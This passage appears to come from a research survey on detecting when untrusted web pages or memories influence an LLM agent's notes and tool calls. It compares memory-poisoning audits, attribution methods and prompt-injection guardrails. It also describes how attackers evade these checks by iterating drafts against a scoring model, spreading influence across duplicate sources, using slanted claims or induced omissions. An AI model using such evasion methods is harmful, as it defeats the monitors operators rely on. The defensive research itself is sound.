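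Their test first runs the agents three times to confirm that the harm occurs in most runs. It then removes the document that the agents retrieve most often and runs them three more times. If the harm continues, the test restores that document and removes the next one, until a removal stops the harm. It found the planted document in 21 of 25 attacks and identified no document as the cause in 14 harmless scenarios. In one of the four failures, the harm did not recur in the initial runs, and the team's figure of 87.5 per cent excludes that case. In the other three, the model continued to include patient identifiers after the planted document was removed, apparently because the medical text in the store was enough to prompt them.

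These figures are less certain than they look. The 25 attacks used only eight different planted documents. The team ran the experiment six times, changing the number of trials and replacing one document between runs, and treated the sixth run as definitive because it was the first to meet all their targets. Across the six runs, the test found between 76 and 84 per cent of the attacks, and two runs had one false alarm each. Even without the other runs, finding no false alarms in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 19 per cent. The test also removes only one document at a time, so it can miss harm that several documents produce together.

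In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) combine removal with a check for contradictions between memories. They used an attack in which an ordinary user plants false memories by talking to the agent. In one task, these memories made the agent wrongly answer questions containing the word "food". In the other, they made a shopping agent buy a particular brand when someone asked for a toothbrush. For each harmful result, MemAudit removes one retrieved memory at a time, reruns the agent, and records how much the harm falls. It also scores how strongly each memory contradicts others on similar subjects. It then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.6 on the first, and deletes the highest-ranking memories.

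With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack succeeded at these rates:

| Task | Before the audit | After random deletion | After removal test alone | After contradiction score alone | After MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 70.0% | 74.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Shopping | 83.3% | 87.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |

With the removal test alone, a third to a half of the attacks still worked, so the perfect result depends on combining the scores. It also depends on the weight. When Tan and colleagues set the weight to 0.4 or 0.8, between 29 and 36 per cent of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. An operator with a different store of memories would not know the best weight in advance.

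MemAudit also stopped working when the attacker had planted enough memories. In these tests, false memories made up 20 per cent of the store for questions and 15 per cent for shopping. When the share for questions was 25 per cent, the attack still succeeded 60 per cent of the time after the audit. When the share for shopping was 24 per cent, the attack succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, about as often as before the audit. With that many false memories, removing one leaves others that produce the same behaviour. The false memories are also consistent with each other, so they no longer stand out as contradictions. Tan and colleagues suggest that an operator in this position should restore an earlier copy of the memory.

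## Why the tests miss real influence, and how often

Scores for a finished note can miss an influence when sources are redundant, just as MemAudit did. They can also miss one when the model is almost certain of its words, when the untrusted text led the agent to leave something out, or when the effect on each note is too small to detect.

### Details with more than one source

Suppose the runbook gives no disk limit, and the agent has read two forum pages that both recommend 80 per cent. If a tester removes either page, the agent can still get the figure from the other. Both pages therefore get a leave-one-out score near zero, even though the figure came from untrusted text.

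Xu and colleagues prove the general result in *Sightline*. Suppose a prompt contains two or more interchangeable copies of some content, and the output depends only on whether at least one copy remains. Then removing a single copy has no effect, because the output changes only if every copy is removed.

The tolerance test avoids this problem by removing all the untrusted text together, which takes out every untrusted copy even if the tester does not know where the copies are. The meaning of the result depends on where else the figure appears:

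| Where the disk limit appears | Remove one forum page | Remove all untrusted text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two forum pages | No effect | Large effect | The figure came from strangers |
| A forum page and the runbook | No effect | No effect | The runbook alone supports the figure |
| A forum page and the agent's own summary of it | No effect | Large effect, if the summary goes too | The summary counts as untrusted |
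| A forum page and the model's training data | No effect | No effect | The model would have written the figure anyway |

When the runbook also gives the limit, zero is the right score for a taint label, even if the model copied the figure from the forum page. This holds only for what the two sources share. If the runbook gives 80 per cent as a maximum and the forum page gives it as a target, a note that calls it a target still depends on the forum page.

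A tester cannot remove what the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), a study of attribution methods, treats this knowledge as a possible source of the output alongside the context. In its version of leave-one-out, if removing each part of the context never makes the output less likely, the method attributes the output to the model's own knowledge. If two forum pages give the same figure, removing either one may not make the output less likely, so this rule could attribute the figure to the model's knowledge even though the model had just read it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts information as non-influential if it only reinforces an answer that the model would have given anyway. That rule is sensible for taint labels, but the method removes one piece of information at a time, so it would also count both forum pages as non-influential.

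Duplicates are common in ordinary documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) took questions about long documents from an existing benchmark and looked for other copies of the facts needed to answer them. For about one question in five, they found a copy outside the passage that the benchmark listed as the source. For financial reports, the share was 14 of 26. They then tested four models on inputs that contained such a copy. For 41 to 56 per cent of the questions that a model had answered correctly, the answer stayed correct when they hid only the listed passage but became wrong when they hid every known copy. In all of these cases, a test that removed one passage would have missed the model's dependence on the fact. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and a language model did the original search for copies, although two people checked part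 of its work.

Duplicates also lower ContextCite's scores, even though it removes several sources at once. In the same tests, a passage with a copy elsewhere received about a third of the score of a passage without one. A system that cleared every source below a fixed score could therefore clear all the copies. Similarly, *MeClear* (2026) proves that a stored memory with a leave-one-out score of zero can still be harmful when another memory can take its place. Its method instead averages each memory's effect over many combinations. Attention tends to err in the safer direction. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that attention can give duplicates too much credit, which would leave an unnecessary label on the disk limit.

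Published accuracy figures may understate this problem because some tests leave out the hard cases. Yuan and colleagues examined a benchmark that uses removal to identify the correct source passage. It kept 68 per cent of the questions without a duplicate passage but only 37 per cent of those with one. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) excludes redundant workflows from its standard evaluation because leave-one-out is known to fail on them.

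### Outputs that the model is almost certain of

Gradient methods have a different weakness. Suppose the model is about to write either "skip" or "compare" in an instruction about the checksum. Let u stand for the advice on the forum page, where 1 means that the check is obsolete, −1 means that it is essential, and 0 means no advice. Suppose also that the log-odds of "skip" are 20u. The actual page has u = 1, so

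P(skip) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.999999998

The page determined the model's choice of "skip", since a page with the opposite advice would make it write "compare" with the same near certainty. Yet the gradient of log P(skip) with respect to u is 20 × (1 − P(skip)), or about 0.00000004, so by this measure the page has practically no influence.

The numbers in this example come from a proof by Xu and colleagues, who also give a general limit:

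size of gradient ≤ √2 × (1 − p) × J

Here p is the probability of the token the model wrote, and J measures how strongly the page's embeddings affect the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens. As p approaches 1, the limit approaches zero as long as J stays bounded. The sensitivity that GIF measures has a similar limit. A tiny score can therefore mean either that the page had no effect or that it made the token nearly certain. For about one in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B, less than 1 per cent of the probability went to other tokens.

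Removing the page is a large change, so it usually reveals the influence. In the example, removing it lowers u from 1 to 0 and the probability of "skip" from almost 1 to 0.5, which gives a leave-one-out score of about 0.7. But removal also shows little if the model would very probably have written the same word without the page. If the word's probability is at least 0.99 both with and without the page, the score cannot exceed about 0.01. The page was then unnecessary for that word, although a page with different advice might have changed it.

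### Omissions and corrections

The checksum step is missing from the note, so there are no words to score. A tester who suspects that a particular fact is missing can work from the source instead. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) does this for summaries by replacing the fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measuring how much less likely the summary becomes. The likelihood should drop sharply if the summary contains the fact and hardly change if it doesn't.

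They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair left out a chosen fact but kept the other content. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. With four models, the method scored between 76 and 83, compared with 64 for the best method that only read the texts. When they instead altered facts that belonged to other pairs, the score fell to between 53 and 55, so the method responds to the chosen fact.

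The probability of a summary also changes when someone merely rephrases the source. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted this effect, the scores fell to between 59 and 62. Much of the apparent success may therefore come from matching words.

For the backup note, a tester could change the runbook's instruction from comparing a checksum to checking a digital signature. If the note's probability stays the same, the note probably omits the instruction. To find out whether the forum page caused the omission, the tester would have to repeat the test on notes written without the page. The tester must also choose which facts to check, but a runbook is short enough to check every instruction.

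Asking a language model what is missing from a note can be unreliable. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at spotting text removed from a document, and that they did worse when less was missing, so a single missing step in a note is probably hard for them to spot. Models did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap, but real notes have no such placeholders. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

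Untrusted text can also cause a change to a note that doesn't resemble the text. Suppose the forum page recommends starting the backup at 04:00, and the agent adds a warning to keep the start time at 02:30. The agent would not have written the warning without the page, but the warning rejects the page's advice. *Did the Model Use That?* counts information like this as non-influential because the final answer does not match it. For taint labels, this would be a missed case of influence, because a stranger's text caused the agent to write the warning.

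### Weak influence spread over many notes

A source can have a small effect on each of many notes. Suppose an agent writes 100 notes after reading the forum page, each with a leave-one-out score of 0.05, and the system removes the taint label from any note that scores below 0.5. All 100 notes lose the label, but their scores add up to 5, which means the whole set is about 150 times less likely without the page.

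The practical harm can also be spread across many notes. If the page raises the share of notes without a checksum step from 5 to 6 per cent, 1,000 notes will include about ten extra omissions, and nobody can tell which ten the page caused. A system could add up each source's scores over all the notes written after the agent read that source, but any systematic error in the score, such as the effect of a longer context, would add up too.

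Repeating a test and taking a majority vote can miss more weak influence than testing once. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) study stored memories that change what an agent does. To label a memory, they replay the agent's run three times with the memory intact and three times with it neutralised, and count an effect only if it appears in at least two of the three comparisons. If a memory changes the agent's action in one run out of five, this rule detects the effect only about 10 per cent of the time. The rule suits their purpose of finding memories that clearly cause harm, but it filters out weak influence. The paper also cites an attack that combines fragments which look harmless individually.

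Ordinary activity logs may not reveal weak effects either. According to *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), if an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, its success or failure doesn't reveal the value of any single memory. In a simple additive model, the expected result is a baseline plus the values of the k memories the agent retrieves. Adding 1 to the value of every memory and subtracting k from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged, so the log is equally consistent with every memory helping slightly and with none having any effect.

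### How Sightline works

*Sightline*, from November 2026, is the largest test so far of how often these methods miss an influence in calls from real programs. Xu and colleagues also propose a method of their own, which uses attention but does not treat all attention as influence. It works on one recorded model call at a time:

1. Run the recorded prompt and output through the model once.
2. For every attention head, measure how much attention the output pays to each input: the average, the highest value, and the input's share of the attention that goes to the prompt.
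3. Combine these measurements into one score, using weights learned from labelled examples.
4. Report the input as reaching the output if its score is at or above a threshold, and clear it otherwise.

For Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, this gives 3,456 measurements per input. The paper combines them with what it calls a readout, a logistic regression that predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum. Some weights can be negative, so more attention from certain heads can count as evidence that the model did not use an input. Negative weights matter because one head may cancel what another contributes. When the team allowed only positive effects, the AUROC on development data fell from 96.5 to about 92.

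Xu and colleagues prove that small changes to an input can affect a standard transformer's output only through attention. They also prove that faint attention can still matter. In one constructed example, a head gives an input about two billionths of its attention, yet changing that input reverses the output. They found nothing so extreme in practice. In Qwen3-8B, each of the 11,746 true flows (inputs that reach the output) they examined received at least 1 per cent of the attention from at least 11 heads. The guarantee against misses therefore has to come from labelled data rather than the proof.

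### The data and the labels

The main test used 2,842 places in open-source programs where the code calls a language model, drawn from 2,103 repository families (a repository and its copies). Four open models each produced outputs for 4,918 inputs. The team fitted the readout on an older collection that shared no repositories with the new one, so the test measures how well the method works on unfamiliar programs.

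Recording real inputs would have required each program's users, services and access keys, so a language model read the surrounding code and proposed a plausible value for each input. Three of the paper's authors judged 95 of 100 such values plausible. When other models regenerated the values, the label stayed the same for 96 to 98 per cent of inputs. Still, a plausible search query is likely to be tidier than a real web page.

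Three language models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, labelled whether each input had reached the output. Each answered separately, then was shown the others' reasons in up to three rounds of discussion. The final label was the one at least two models gave. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.74 when two of the authors also labelled a sample of 200.

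These labels define what counts as a miss. Because reach requires visible use, the labellers may have marked some inputs as having no effect when they caused an omission. If *Sightline* cleared such an input, the test would count that as a success. The labels also describe only the value in the recorded call. Xu and colleagues, who introduced this labelling procedure in an earlier study, had people review 30 cases in which the models had labelled an input "Ignored". In four, the reviewers judged that someone who controlled the input could still affect a dangerous operation.

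In one check that did not rely on the labellers, the team put a unique name, number or address into an input and kept the 476 outputs that repeated it word for word. *Sightline* detected all 476 flows, while RTBAS and AttnTrace missed many. This suggests that *Sightline* can catch copied details such as the mirror's name, but verbatim copying is the easiest kind of influence to find.

### Comparison with seven other methods

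The table gives the range of results across the four models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for inputs that flow and inputs that do not. A system that reported every input as flowing would score about 47. The last column gives the share of non-flowing inputs that each method cleared with its threshold set to miss about 1 per cent of true flows.

| Method | Macro-F1 | AUROC, duplicated content | AUROC, most certain outputs | Non-flows cleared |
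|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 | 43.9–65.6% |
| Replacement | 78.7–80.5 | 88.3–91.8 | 87.3–90.1 | 15.0–22.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 75.2–78.8 | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 | 13.2–18.9% |
| ContextCite | 76.6–79.1 | 64.9–90.4 | 89.4–90.2 | 14.6–18.8% |
| RTBAS | 72.9–74.1 | 84.2–98.7 | 82.8–88.5 | 14.7–29.4% |
| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 88.2–99.6 | 87.9–89.4 | 1.1–37.7% |
| AttnTrace | 65.2–70.3 | 70.6–95.9 | 78.6–86.3 | 21.8–26.8% |
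| GIF, over 32 tokens | 59.6–67.8 | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 | 0.6–12.1% |

*Sightline* has a moderate lead in overall accuracy. On three models, it beat the best alternative by 4.5 to 6.2 points. That alternative, replacement, swaps an input for text written by a language model. On the fourth model, Nemotron, *Sightline*'s lead over replacement and ContextCite could be due to chance. Nemotron uses attention in only 4 of its 42 layers, so the method has less to measure.

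The gap is much larger for duplicated content. The team added an unrelated passage and two extra copies of an input to the prompt, then checked whether each method ranked the original input above the unrelated passage. The extra copies lowered leave-one-out's score from 92.9–96.6 to 54.0–68.8, and the lowest score was little better than guessing.

That result needs care when applied to taint labels, because the test did not distinguish trusted copies from untrusted ones. If both copies are on forum pages, leave-one-out misses the pages' influence, which is a dangerous mistake. If one copy is in the runbook, leave-one-out correctly indicates that the note does not need the forum page, while *Sightline* would probably report that the page reached the note. *Sightline* also does not compare leave-one-out with the simple remedy of removing all untrusted sources at once.

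For the most certain outputs, GIF fell 19 to 34 points behind *Sightline*, as expected from the limit on gradients. Removal can fail here too if the tester tries only one replacement. In 84 cases from this group, one replacement left the output unchanged but another changed it. *Sightline* reported 79.8 per cent of these flows, ContextCite 61.9 per cent and leave-one-out 46.4 per cent.

Xu and colleagues implemented all the competing methods themselves, which could put those methods at a disadvantage, but they used the same code and settings for every model and a stronger version of GIF than the original. *Sightline* also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of labels used to evaluate it, whereas leave-one-out was never designed to predict such labels. To test this, the team trained a similar readout for each competing method on the same labels, and all seven still trailed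 *Sightline* by 3.2 to 23.8 points. The results are new, and other groups will need to repeat them.

### Closed models and agents

A closed model's attention is not available, so *Sightline* can have an open model read the recorded prompt and output instead. *Sightline* tested this by treating each of its four models as closed and using the other three as readers. On average, macro-F1 was 0.4 points lower than when the model read its own calls, with differences ranging from 4.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher. All four models have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the test does not show how well a small reader would work on calls from a much larger model.

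The team also tested *Sightline* on an agent running Qwen3-8B in AgentDojo, with injected text meant to redirect it. They examined 120 steps from 106 runs and set the target miss rate at 5 per cent. *Sightline* removed 50.0 per cent of label creep and missed 3.9 per cent of true flows, measured per run. AttnTrace removed 38.3 per cent, and the other methods removed at most 15.7 per cent.

A policy that blocked consequential tool calls labelled untrusted by *Sightline* stopped all 34 calls that would have carried out an attack. With so few calls, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 8 per cent.

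A note keeps its taint label until the system has cleared every untrusted input that the agent read, so removing half of the unwarranted labels does not clear half of the wrongly tainted notes. Suppose an agent read three forum pages that did not affect the note, and the tool has a 50% chance of clearing each one. If the results are independent, the tool clears all three only one time in eight. The experiment also covered tool calls, which are usually shorter and more rigid than notes.

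### Setting a threshold for a chosen miss rate

The 1 and 5 per cent targets rely on conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a decision with a limit on its error rate. For *Sightline*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect n clusters of labelled examples, each with at least one true flow. A cluster is a repository family, because a method that misses one flow in a program is likely to miss similar ones.
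2. Choose one true flow at random from each cluster and record its score.
3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and let k be the whole part of α × (n + 1).
4. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest of the n scores, and clear an input only if it scores below the threshold.

The guarantee assumes that a new cluster comes from the same source as the old ones. The score of its flow is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. At most k of those places lie below the threshold, so the chance of missing the flow is at most k / (n + 1), which is no more than α.

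A 1 per cent target therefore needs at least 99 labelled clusters. With 98, α × (n + 1) is 0.99, so k is 0 and the system can clear nothing. With 99, k is 1, and the system clears only inputs that score below all 99 known flows. With 1,000 clusters, about as many as Xu and colleagues used, k is 10. A 5 per cent target needs only 19 clusters. To use a 1 per cent target for notes, an operator would need 99 separate tasks in which someone had established that an input affected the note. Ninety-nine notes from one long task would not be enough, because they would probably share the same errors.

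The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With 99 clusters and a 1 per cent target, the threshold's true miss rate exceeds 1 per cent for about 37 per cent of calibration sets and exceeds 3 per cent for about 5 per cent. An operator can demand a threshold whose miss rate has at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the target, but this requires 230 clusters. Under that stricter rule, *Sightline* still cleared 33.7 to 58.0 per cent of non-flows.

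A method with a low average miss rate can still do badly on some groups of cases. In a separate analysis with Qwen3-8B, the team set every method to miss 5 per cent of true flows overall. Among the fifth of outputs that the model was most certain of, GIF missed 27.4 per cent, leave-one-out 18.5 per cent and *Sightline* 10.1 per cent. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth corrected this, and with a 1 per cent target, *Sightline* then missed less than 1 per cent in every fifth. This approach requires enough labelled clusters in each fifth.

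Calibration makes a poor score safe, but the method can then clear very few inputs. If more than 1 per cent of true flows score close to zero, a 1 per cent target pushes the threshold down to that level, and the method can clear only inputs that score even lower. This explains why GIF cleared so few inputs in the comparison.

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones. When the team calibrated *Sightline* on the older collection of programs and tested it on the newer one, it still missed about 1 per cent of flows and cleared 43.8 to 60.1 per cent of non-flows. But both collections contain open-source programs, and an agent's notes may differ from either. The assumption also fails if an attacker can choose text that scores unusually low.

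### How many cleared inputs really had an effect

The miss rate is the share of true flows that the system clears. A 1 per cent miss rate therefore does not mean that 99 per cent of cleared inputs had no effect. Someone who relies on a cleared label needs to know the share of cleared inputs that were true flows, which also depends on how common flows are.

In the *Sightline* data, about 87 per cent of inputs reached the output. Suppose a system tests 1,000 such inputs, misses 1 per cent of the flows and clears 60 per cent of the non-flows:

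- 870 inputs flow, and the system wrongly clears 1 per cent of them, or 8.7.
- 130 inputs do not flow, and the system correctly clears 60 per cent of them, or 78.
- The system clears 86.7 inputs in total, and 8.7 / 86.7 is about 10 per cent.

About one cleared input in ten therefore did reach the output. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of flowing inputs, and for a less cautious setting close to the one in the agent experiment:

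| Share of inputs that flow | Miss 1% of flows, clear 60% of non-flows | Miss 5% of flows, clear 50% of non-flows |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 10% of cleared inputs did flow | 40% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

It is not known which row applies to an agent's notes. The programs in the *Sightline* data mostly insert an input because the task needs it, so a high share is unsurprising. An agent may read many pages unrelated to a particular note. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, only about 3 to 11 per cent of retrieved memories changed the agent's next action or the outcome in the ways they counted. Their definition is narrower than reach, so the two shares are not directly comparable, but the share for notes could lie anywhere between them. An operator would have to label a sample of real notes to find out.

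The calculation also treats a rate per call site as a rate per input. A call site is one place in a program that calls a model, and the *Sightline* guarantee concerns a flow chosen at random from a call site chosen at random. A call site with 50 flows therefore counts the same as a call site with one. In an extreme case, 99 call sites might have one flow each, all detected, while another has 50 flows, all missed. The miss rate per call site would be 1 per cent, but the system would have missed 50 of 149 flows, or about a third. An agent's context is usually a long prompt with many inputs. If misses cluster in such prompts, the true share of wrongly cleared inputs could be well above one in ten.

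## What changes when an attacker wrote the untrusted text

Conformal calibration can set a threshold that misses 1 per cent of true flows, but the guarantee holds only when new cases resemble the labelled ones. An attacker can look for text that influences the note and still scores below the threshold, so the attacker's chance of success can exceed 1 per cent.

An attacker can defeat the guarantee even by guesswork. Suppose an attacker drafts many versions of the forum page, each of which would influence the note and has an independent 1 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold. If the attacker can check the scores and post the lowest-scoring draft, 100 drafts give a 63 per cent chance that it passes the test, and 300 give a 95 per cent chance. Checking the scores requires a copy of the test, but some tests use open models that anyone can download. Kim and colleagues therefore advise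 operators to keep secret which model CausalArmor uses for scoring, or to change it regularly.

If the test misses a text once, it will probably miss it again, because the same text in a similar context gets a similar score. The miss rate for a page containing that text is then close to 100 per cent, even if the average for ordinary pages is still 1 per cent.

Adding known attacks to the calibration data may not help much. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. For one defence, a model trained on examples of attacks, AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2 per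 cent of the time, but an adapted attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

The figures for the 12 defences show that a low failure rate on a fixed set of attacks predicts little about how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts. That caution applies to *Sightline*'s agent experiment, in which it stopped all 34 attack calls. The figures do not give a failure rate for *Sightline* or ContextCite, because none of the 12 defences scores a source's influence on a note.

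### Instructions and slanted content

The forum page could contain an instruction that the agent obeys as if it came from the user. Or it could contain no instruction, only claims, praise or warnings that lead the agent to a different conclusion. The position paper *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of attack judgement manipulation. Its examples are a research paper whose self-praise makes a reviewing agent too generous, and product reviews that mislead a shopping agent. The remark that the checksum is obsolete could work the same way, since it does not tell the agent to do anything.

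Qu and colleagues define the property that such an attack violates:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the untrusted text the agent has to read, J is the agent's decision, and δ is any change to d that does not alter the correct answer. A system has judgement integrity if no such change affects its decision.

The definition works well for empty praise but is harder to apply to the forum remark. Whether the checksum is obsolete matters to the repair, and a careful reader might reasonably give the claim some weight even if it later proved false. A tester also rarely knows which words are the δ. Deleting the whole forum page removes useful facts along with any slant, so if the note changes, the tester can't tell which caused it. That ambiguity is acceptable for a taint label, because both count as untrusted influence.

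The available tests differ in what they can detect:

| Test | Injected instruction | Slanted content |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | Detectable if it led the agent to add or change words | Detectable if it changed the words; an omission has no score |
| Comparing groups of notes | Detectable if it changes the notes often enough | The same, including omissions |
| Comparing what later agents do | Detectable if they act on it during the test | The same, including changes of tone |
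| Checks on tool calls | Detectable if it leads to a call | Usually missed unless it changes a call |

The last row reflects a gap that Qu and colleagues found in existing defences. A system such as CaMeL can keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's tools and track where each tool argument came from. But an agent that reviews a paper or compares repair methods has to base its judgement on the untrusted text, so the system cannot simply keep that text away from the judgement. The agent can also reach a biased conclusion without making any unauthorised tool call. Qu and colleagues regard stronger guarantees for judgement as an open problem.

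### Three guardrails for tool calls

Researchers defending against attackers have tried counterfactual tests mainly on agents' actions. MELON, CausalArmor and AttriGuard each check a tool call before it takes effect, but they change different parts of the context.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, mask the user's task. Their reasoning is that an agent needs to know the task to do its job, but not to obey an instruction planted in a web page. At each step, MELON works as follows:

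1. Keep the tool results, but replace the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the results and follow any instructions in them.
2. Run the model on this masked context and record any tool calls it makes.
3. Compare each call in the real run with all the recorded calls, using embeddings.
4. Stop the agent if any pair is too similar.

MELON keeps the recorded calls from earlier steps because the masked run, with no user task to finish, may reach the planted task sooner.

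CausalArmor removes one source at a time. When the agent proposes a consequential action, Kim and colleagues compute a leave-one-out score per token for the user's request and for each untrusted tool result. They flag a result X if

score(X) > score(user's request) − τ

The margin τ is zero by default, so CausalArmor flags any untrusted text that supports the action more strongly than the user does. It then cleans the flagged text and has the agent decide again. Raising τ makes it flag more text.

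*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the facts in untrusted text while weakening its power to direct the agent. A language model rewrites each tool result, turning structured data into ordinary sentences and direct address into third-person description. A stricter setting also puts claims that an action is necessary into more neutral terms. The system then has the agent choose its next step again, given the rewritten results and its original earlier actions. If the agent makes the same tool call it first proposed, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a second model judges whether the proposed call still fits the user's task.

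AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed, which prevents small differences from building up but also preserves the agent's earlier reasoning. It therefore has the same weakness as a shallow replay.

All three teams used AgentDojo, which plants instructions in the tool results of agents doing tasks such as banking and booking travel. The table gives averages over fixed attacks, with the figure without the guardrail first:

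| Guardrail | Agent's model | Attack success | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | GPT-4o | 16.06% → 0.24% | 80.41% → 68.04% |
| CausalArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% → 0.5% | 53.61% → 56.26% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.89% → 0% | 57.61% → 67.39% |

The developers ran these tests themselves, on different selections of attacks and tasks, so the results can't be used to rank the guardrails. A later section covers an independent audit.

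The effect on ordinary work also varied between models. CausalArmor reduced the share of tasks completed by six to seven percentage points with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, and AttriGuard reduced it by about five points with Llama-3.3-70B. MELON stopped nine ordinary tasks on GPT-4o, all of which asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks were real security risks, but the agent would still have failed to help a user who wanted them done.

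AttriGuard's result of zero leaves out 62 of the 944 attack cases, which He and colleagues removed because they fell outside the system's aims. Some were attacks that work only through the text the agent writes, and others were tasks in which the user leaves a decision to untrusted content. An attack on a note can easily fall into the first category.

### Results when attackers adapt

MELON did badly against adaptive attacks. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, attacks by Nasr et al. succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without using any knowledge of the defence, and in 95 per cent with full knowledge. He et al. tested MELON with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a sample of 61 cases. Fixed attacks never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 82 per cent of cases when the attacker could make 200 attempts per case, and in 90 per cent with 500 attempts.

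Zhu and colleagues do offer a mathematical guarantee, for a version of MELON that averages the results of n different masking prompts:

chance of a miss ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

Here μ is the expected similarity between the real and masked calls during an attack, and θ is the threshold for raising an alarm. With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the limit on the chance of a miss is about 0.03 per cent. But the formula holds only when μ is above θ, and an attacker would want to find text that lowers μ. If μ falls to 0.3, the detector will almost always miss the attack, and adding more prompts makes a miss even more likely. Like a calibrated threshold, the guarantee depends on a quantity that the attacker can influence.

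Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, where an attacker model reads the conversation and tailors its text to it. This is a harder test than a fixed set of attacks. On 115 retail tasks with Gemini 3 Pro, the guardrail reduced the attack success rate from 88.87 to 3.65 per cent, while the share of tasks completed without an attack fell only from 73.57 to 70.96 per cent. The paper does not report a test in which the attacker adapted to CausalArmor itself.

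Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that an attack succeeds during a run:

chance of success ≤ T × m × exp(−(β + γ))

T is the number of steps, m is the number of harmful actions available, β is the agent's own preference for the proper action, and γ is the extra margin gained by cleaning the text. With T = 20 and m = 10, β + γ must be at least 9.9 to keep the limit below 1 per cent. The paper gives indirect evidence that β and γ are positive but does not measure them. An attack that survives the cleaning could make γ small or negative.

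CausalArmor can also miss influence spread over several sources when no single source outweighs the user's request. Kim and colleagues think it is difficult to spread influence this way in natural language, and suggest scoring groups of sources as a future improvement. They say the system "should not be treated as a standalone safety solution".

AttriGuard held up better than the other defences in He and colleagues' tests. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 with Llama-3.3-70B. The sample is small, so the true rates could be as high as 16 and 20 per cent. The team also used a stricter setting than in its main experiments. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 attempts per case did not increase the success rate on Gemini, which suggests that the low rate there is not due to stopping the search too soon.

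Human attackers might still do better. He and colleagues used only automated attacks, and when Nasr and colleagues compared the two on one set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. But He and colleagues also gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence and a view of the agent's inputs and outputs, which they consider unlikely in practice. Their figures are therefore stress-test results and do not predict how often real attacks would succeed.

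All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. Visiting it could pass for a sensible way to gather information for the user's task, so the agent did it even after AttriGuard had weakened the text. Using the mirror in the backup note could likewise pass for a sensible step, because looking for another download server is a natural part of the repair.

### From tool calls to notes

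A tool call consists of a name and a few arguments, but a note is mostly free text, which these guardrails handle poorly. When Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's whole responses instead of only its tool calls, attack success on GPT-4o rose from 0.95 to 17.33 per cent under the strongest attack. Two responses can carry out the same planted task in different words. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, not the body. Of 66 missed attacks they examined, 73 per cent worked through the agent's text instead of a tool call.

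The guardrails' tests also don't suit notes. CausalArmor looks for actions that untrusted text supports more strongly than the user's request does, but a useful note often records facts the user didn't know. The employee never mentioned a mirror, so the forum page would outweigh the request as the source of that line even if the mirror were genuine. AttriGuard could make the opposite mistake. Its rewrite of the page is meant to preserve facts, so it should still contain the mirror's name. If saving a note is a tool call, the call would probably appear in both runs, and the note would pass with the mirror in it.

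None of the three guardrails is designed to catch an omission, because each starts with a call the agent has proposed. If the agent skips the checksum step, there is no call for that step to check.

An attacker can also alter a note subtly. For example, a page might lead the agent to soften a warning or describe a required step as optional, which is less obvious than an error like sending money to the wrong account. A change this small could fall below the threshold of any test and still affect what the next agent does.

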